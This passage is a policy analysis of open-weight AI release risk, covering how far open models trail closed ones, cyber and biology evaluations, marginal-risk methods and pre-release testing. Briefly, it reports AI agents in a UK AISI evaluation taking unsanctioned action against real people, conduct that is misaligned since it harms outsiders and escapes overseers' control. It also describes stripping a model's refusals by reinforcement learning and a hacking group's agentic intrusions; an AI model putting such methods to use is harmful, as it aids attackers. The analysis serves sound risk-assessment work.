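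Refusal rates for the unaltered model give very little evidence of whether safeguards will last once the weights are public. They are still worth having, because many users will never change the model, and refusals can prevent accidents and deter people who aren't trying very hard. But a regulator shouldn't conclude from them that a dangerous ability is out of reach.

Filtering training data deserves more credit if the developer can show that it worked. A useful test would be to train the model further on the missing subject, give it access to relevant documents, and report how much ability came back and what resources that took. The regulator could then treat the filter as increasing the resources an attacker needs, perhaps by a lot where the missing material is scarce and takes expertise to assemble. There is no comparable evidence for cyber skills, so it is safer to assume that an attacker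 can use whatever the model can do.

This standard is less severe than it may sound, because removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. A small model that lacks the ability to plan an attack will still lack it after its safeguards are removed.

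## How far open models trail closed ones, and what misuse is on record

How much an attacker gains by downloading a model depends on how capable it is. The best closed models have generally been ahead of the best open-weight ones, and researchers usually express the gap in months.

### How researchers measure the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag with an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the best model despite the short lag.

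Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one, so comparing a single pair of models can mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

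The result depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required them to score higher outright.

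Epoch gives two reasons why even its stricter figure may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference might come from outside hosts running the open-weight models badly. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

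### The lag in cyberattacks

A general index is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. In July 2026 UK AISI published a separate estimate for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to those suited to a specialist with at least ten years of it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched a closed model released five months before it.

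UK AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

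UK AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has failed to sustain a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. But the testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

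Together, the tests suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research group, found a similar lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a newer estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The estimate doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again, because Epoch and UK AISI used different tests. Epoch's cyber index mostly measures how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

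GLM-5.3 is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8. On a test of writing exploits, it scored 54.4 per cent, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0. A single estimate of how far open models trail in cyber capability averages over these two skills, and an attacker needs both.

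### What dates the lag suggests

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", one of UK AISI's full attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the first open-weight model would finish "The Last Ones" between August and November 2026.

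By the start of November, there was no public report of an open-weight model finishing the attack. GLM-5.3 was the obvious candidate, but it probably isn't good enough. If it trails closed models by 6 to 7 months, its September release would match closed models from March at the latest, before Mythos Preview appeared. UK AISI's tests also found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. An open-weight model could still finish the attack before the end of November, but it would probably have to be better than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

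Open-weight models could plausibly take longer than the usual lag to match Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend. At their usual pace, open-weight developers would need those seven months on top of the normal lag, and would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Forecasts of an earlier match assume that developers can copy a sudden jump as quickly as they copied gradual progress. UK AISI says its results don't predict whether they can.

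On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Adding the same lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. This illustrates what the lag would mean, but it is a poor forecast because "Critical" is OpenAI's judgement about its own model, so there is no score for an open-weight model to match. The lag could also change, for instance if Chinese developers began to hold back their strongest weights.

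### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of this period as an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, the cost of building another falls every year, so efforts to keep the ability from spreading will eventually fail. Toner argues that governments and companies should use the time before that happens to make society harder to harm. UK AISI describes the cyber lag in much the same way, as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have comparable models without the safeguards.

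Firefox illustrates both the benefits and the risks of that window. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months. But Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive the update and learn where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the exploits required only one click from the victim.

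Defenders have to get fixes installed on people's machines as well as write them. *A year to fix security*, software developer jyn's warning about a smaller version of GLM-5.3, calls installation the hard part that remains. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to take equipment out of service. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, similarly objects that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

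Governments have also been slow to prepare. In June 2026 leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. These delays matter because the half-year lag between closed and open models helps only organisations that are ready to act when it begins.

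### Attacks on record

The largest documented case of hackers using a model from an open-weight developer began on 17 October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a spying group it links to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

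CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases.

Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a program that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives the model a command line, a shared record of the agents' findings, and a planner that divides the intrusion into tasks. The group ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

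#### What the model contributed

ARTEX's main contribution was speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Its agents also tried several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike concluded that this probably let one operator attack more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than would be feasible by hand.

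Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes human operators choosing the targets and stepping in at decision points, while the agents used familiar techniques. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from that body's mail server in 2022. The file contained authentication keys that had probably never been replaced. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes, then reached the internal network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. A capable hacker with the same files could probably have done this without AI, but not to so many organisations in 11 days.

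Vapor Panda had been spying on governments and companies since 2021. Chinese groups could also move quickly without ARTEX. In December 2025, two other groups were exploiting a critical flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an earlier case, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026. One man in the Chinese city of Zhuhai used a DeepSeek agent that chose promising flaws by itself and tried to exploit three of them, but all three attempts failed. He then stole data through a fourth flaw by hand. Vapor Panda's agents were far more successful, although they also had better information and a practised team behind them. Even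 after that campaign, Google's threat researchers saw no evidence of hacking without a human in charge.

#### Whether open weights made the difference

It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own machines or used a hosted service. If it used a hosted service, the provider could have cut off its access, and publishing the weights mattered less. ARTEX's documentation also suggests it can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

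Price may help explain the choice. In UK AISI's tests, an attack simulation using 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, which would cost about $17 at the DeepSeek rate and $1,200 at the Claude rate. The actual costs surely differed, since the intrusion CrowdStrike describes used different prompts and perhaps another DeepSeek model. A government could afford either price to attack one ministry, but the difference adds up over 200 targets.

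The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is cheap and reasonably powerful and has few barriers against cyberattacks. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the firm says that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and TeamT5 often couldn't identify which model the hackers had used.

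Hackers have misused closed models too. One group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a Chinese seller of hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help decrypting stolen messages. But TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Defenders can tell from the lag between closed and open models when a new ability becomes available to download. Attackers may take longer to adopt it, because they seem to want a model that is good enough, cheap and willing to help.

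CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from investigators knowing what to look for, and the count does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. ARTEX's creator withdrew the code in October because of its misuse, but copies are still circulating.

### The biology trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material.

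In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it. The groups were nearly equal in size, so this was about four people against five. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

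The participants used models from mid-2025, and people can now download better ones. On Epoch AI's general index, the strongest models released by July 2025 scored about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and the best closed model that month scored about 159. The margins of error on the first two scores overlap, and a higher score doesn't prove that a model is better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Still, it would be reckless to treat a null result from the older models as evidence about the newer ones.

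Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Regulators would benefit much more from a trial that used a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, and enough participants to detect a modest effect, than from another set of exam scores. Some participants should have laboratory training, since they are more likely than novices to get far enough for good advice to matter.

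## Marginal risk, or what one more release adds

The biology trial compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Marginal risk applies the same kind of comparison to a release. It is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model's weights, minus the expected harm if it does not:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

E stands for expected value, the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 20 serious ransomware attacks a year, each costing $10 million. If publishing a model raised the number to 22, the release's marginal risk would be $20 million a year. Criminals might use the model in ten of the 22 attacks, but if they would have carried out eight of those anyway with other tools, the release added only two. Counting every attack that involved the model can therefore greatly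 overstate the risk added by the release.

### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline is the harm expected without the release, which depends on what attackers and defenders would have had anyway. Attackers have textbooks and ordinary hacking tools from the internet. They also have the open-weight models others have published, including copies with the refusals removed, and closed services whose safeguards they can get around. Defenders have spam filters, software updates and the police. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if existing filters catch its emails as reliably as human-written ones.

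Strictly, the baseline should also include whatever other developers would release later. If a rival is going to release an equivalent model in six months, withholding this one prevents only six months of added harm. These later releases are the most speculative part of the baseline and the easiest to abuse.

Some risks have no obvious baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, mostly from past incidents and their frequency, and then adds the models' effect. That works for cyberattacks, but not for loss of control over AI, which could not have happened before AI existed.

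### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure for open-weight models. They adapted it from the way security engineers analyse threats to a computer system:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
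3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, including with the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not established how much open models worsened the threats they described, though this didn't show that the threats were exaggerated. The gap helps explain why the debate had kept repeating itself. One group of researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another correctly replied that the information was already online.

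Marginal risk analysis doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models pose a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune a model on a particular person and run it on a phone.

Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach to judging open-weight releases, but warn that it is hard to estimate because a release's effects depend on how people later use the model. Tse and colleagues build it into a developer's release process. The developer compares the model with existing tools and closed models, and treats an ability that is already cheap and widely available as adding little risk. It repeats the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. The level of scrutiny depends partly on how the model compares with the best closed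 models. Tse and colleagues concede that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with a baseline.

### A cyber case

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps for assessing marginal risk to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

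Those assumptions look much less safe in late 2026. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. One possible threat is a criminal group attacking people who have not installed the latest update. Skilled groups could already exploit a new flaw within a day of its disclosure, so the baseline risk is substantial. Automatic updates are the main existing defence, but they don't reach every organisation quickly.

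The $1,000 price is evidence of the model's ability, but to measure marginal risk, Epoch would also need to know what the same exploits cost with an earlier open-weight model, a closed service or a hired specialist. If GLM-5.2 could do the job for $2,000, the newer release added little. If the only alternative was a specialist charging $50,000, the release let many more groups afford the attack. Defenders can use the model too, but they still have to get their fixes installed. The marginal risk is probably no longer low, but any estimate of its size would need those comparison prices.

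### A biological case

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the company's tests before the August 2025 release. gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

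Gpt-oss seemed to add very little risk beyond R1-0528 and Kimi K2, but it might have added much more beyond the internet alone, since a search engine can't look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The evidence on the comparison with the internet is weak. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack, and the later laboratory trial was too small to rule out a real effect.

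Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A novice working alone may fail in the laboratory however good the advice is, while a trained team with money may need help with only one or two difficult steps. Defences also matter after an attacker has the information. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such measures may do more than restricting information.

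According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. The company also reported that versions it had fine-tuned for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability, and it published the weights. That decision was defensible given what people could already download, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for judging the next release.

### How small increases add up

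Suppose each release raises the existing risk by 5 per cent. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its original level, so it rises by 63 per cent after ten releases and more than doubles after fifteen. A regulator that rejected any release adding more than 10 per cent would approve all of these releases, but would reject a single release that added 63 per cent.

Both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable increases can compound in this way. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models, which makes the growth harder to see. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with others can be useful, but argues that a developer should not justify an open-weight release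 by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that every release gives attackers something they could not get before. The risk from ten equally capable models would not compound this way, because those released after the first would mostly add convenience. The total rises because capability grows, which a count of releases would miss. Still, open-weight models have been improving fast enough that the example is worth taking seriously.

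#### A fixed baseline

One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. The tenth release would then count as a 63 per cent increase instead of 5 per cent. If the limit were 25 per cent above the 2023 level, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail, because it would bring the total increase to about 28 per cent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discussed the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline in 2025 but did not settle it. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to what others have done but leads to what the Forum calls "risk creep".

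The total has risen by 28 percentage points from the fixed baseline. The moving baseline shows how much of that rise a regulator would prevent by blocking the fifth release, which is only about 6 points because the other 22 come from models already in circulation. A regulator should ask for both figures.

#### A cap on the total

A regulator could also set a limit on total risk and refuse any release that would push the total above it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that standards in other fields usually rest on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, and a limit on total risk is closer to that practice.

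A cap on the total risk from releases would require measuring that total, which is difficult. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data, so marginal risk is generally easier to estimate. Someone outside the companies would also have to track the total, because no developer controls what the others publish. And a cap would reward speed, since the developers that published first would use up the allowance.

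Tse and colleagues propose a threshold for releases that is not numerical. A release crosses it when the danger from the model's abilities, its likely users and the places where they run it exceeds what society can absorb. Better defences would therefore allow more capable releases. This is sensible, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

#### Counting the defensive benefits

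The formula already allows for harm that a release prevents, so marginal risk can be negative. Suppose each of the ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent, and defenders using the released model then cut the resulting risk by 3 per cent. The total risk would rise by about 20 per cent instead of 63. If defenders cut it by more than about 4.8 per cent each time, the total would fall.

Open-weight models can plausibly help defenders in cybersecurity, where Hugging Face relied on one after closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. This is harder to believe in biology, where a model might help to design a vaccine but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. An assessor should also count only benefits that depend on publishing the weights. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox bugs with a closed model, so those fixes don't support the case for open release.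 Wider benefits, such as cheaper software or better research, must be judged separately, because Kapoor and colleagues' steps provide no way to weigh them against the risk.

### When a rival's release becomes an excuse

A developer can also exploit marginal risk by arguing that a rival has already carelessly published a dangerous model, so another will hardly make things worse. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparisons with competitors' models.

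OpenAI attached the most conditions. It could relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's definition was much looser. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this definition means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because the other could lead to the same catastrophe.

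The marginal-risk argument also affects closed models. Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models that had less protection. A careless open-weight release could therefore lead companies that publish no weights to loosen their safeguards.

According to Williams and colleagues, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions can fail for open-weight models. Few people can run Kimi K3, so an equally dangerous model that fitted on a single chip would reach far more attackers. GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so an attacker who already has it would gain a lot from a model with the opposite strengths.

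Companies may also misjudge a rival's model or fail to see all its safeguards. This is less of a problem when the rival has published its weights, because anyone can download the model and test it. But a company that wants to release its own model has a reason to conclude that the rival's is dangerous.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives bad medical advice, a second model that does the same will harm more people because it adds users. And if each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

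When enough developers are careless, the risk each one adds can look small. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 99.2 per cent with all three and 96 per cent with any two, so each developer can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the three developers and the 80 per cent figure. The post itself objects that marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risks.

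Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his disease, so each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Some courts would hold all the operators liable anyway.

A developer can be right that releasing its model adds little risk, since withholding it prevents little if attackers already have one that is just as useful to them. But if regulators always accepted this argument, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. A regulator could accept it only when the rival's weights are already public, since otherwise two developers could each cite the other's planned release. The developer should also have to show, by testing both models in their worst-case form, that its own would give the same attackers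 no significant extra help.

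## What is tested and disclosed before a release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as possible and then measured what it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains the methods and their weaknesses in enough detail for readers to follow the assessment step by step.

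### Choosing the threats

No developer can test for every AI risk. Zhang mentions a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists more than 1,700. Nearly all of the leading companies' published safety policies set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy also covers AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level, and they doubted more fine-tuning would get it there.

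Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That choice is debatable, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model.

The developer also has to decide what kind of attacker to test for. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled one with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testing for a skilled attacker still made sense, because novices could download a version that such an attacker had retrained.

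### Drawing out the full ability

According to Zhang, developers mainly test for misuse by running automated tests, asking experts to try to get harmful help from the model, and holding trials like the biology experiment with novices. OpenAI relied mostly on automated tests. A model can do badly on these for reasons an attacker could fix, such as having no web browser. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what the model knew.

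Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with reinforcement learning. The model responded to unsafe requests, and software rewarded the responses that complied. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version's training included web searches during reasoning and specialist questions, some from OpenAI's private collections. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The team therefore used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

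The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or cracks a code to find hidden text. It had a command line, hacking tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked websites that published the solutions.

Such tests can themselves be dangerous. UK AISI has disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the model versions it had deliberately made dangerous.

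### What gpt-oss could do

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the version trained for biology.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
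|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long written questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, averaged | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web search |

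The test with unpublished protocols is probably the most informative about laboratory work. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had carried out themselves and that were not online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. The model had to work out the mistake and could not have memorised the answer. The final test had 52 protocols with three questions each. Gpt-oss did better than the human experts on the long written questions, but even after the extra training it was worse than the experts at debugging protocols.

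The study also tested a safeguard in the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the text gpt-oss saw from several biology-related datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Halving the data apparently had little effect, though it was a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

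The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3 on every test. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from running slow commands, using tools incorrectly and abandoning approaches too early that might have worked, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

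An attacker can also let a model attempt the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when looking for flaws in a private copy of public software, but on a live network they would probably alert the defenders.

#### How far to trust the comparison

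Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what attackers could do with those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They may also have underestimated what attackers could do with gpt-oss, which matters more for safety, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting the filtered documents back.

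The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out within weeks, while testing was still under way. OpenAI concluded that they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would add little beyond them, which made its release easier to justify.

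### Outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They received a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and tools, and had an hour to question the researchers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on debugging protocols, created the test with unpublished protocols, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools, so the review improved the experiment as well as the write-up. But the reviewers were only advisers, and OpenAI could publish the weights without following the other three urgent recommendations.

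The company's internal Safety Advisory Group then judged from the results that the hostile versions were below the High threshold in both fields. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They also expected that even small open models could reach that threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

Tests provide weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model doesn't show a dangerous capability in a test, the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

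This matters less when a model is far below the threshold, as gpt-oss was in cybersecurity, but it becomes a serious problem for stronger models. In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer with the same doubt would have to settle it before publishing the weights.

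### What other developers disclose

According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm mainly by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Some later developers disclosed even less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai released the model in June 2026 without publishing any results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

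When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, it presented the model's cybersecurity skills as an achievement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims a new record among open-source models on cybersecurity tasks, alongside gains in coding and science. Customers who want to secure their software may welcome that score, but a regulator would also want to know how much better the model became at cyberattacks after being fine-tuned for them.

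The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

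The four companies with an F all publish open-weight models, and none of them had published a safety framework by then. Developers can still test open-weight models thoroughly, as OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss. Z.ai has since written a safety framework with Concordia AI. If it applied that framework to its next GLM model, it would disclose far more than it did for GLM-5.2.

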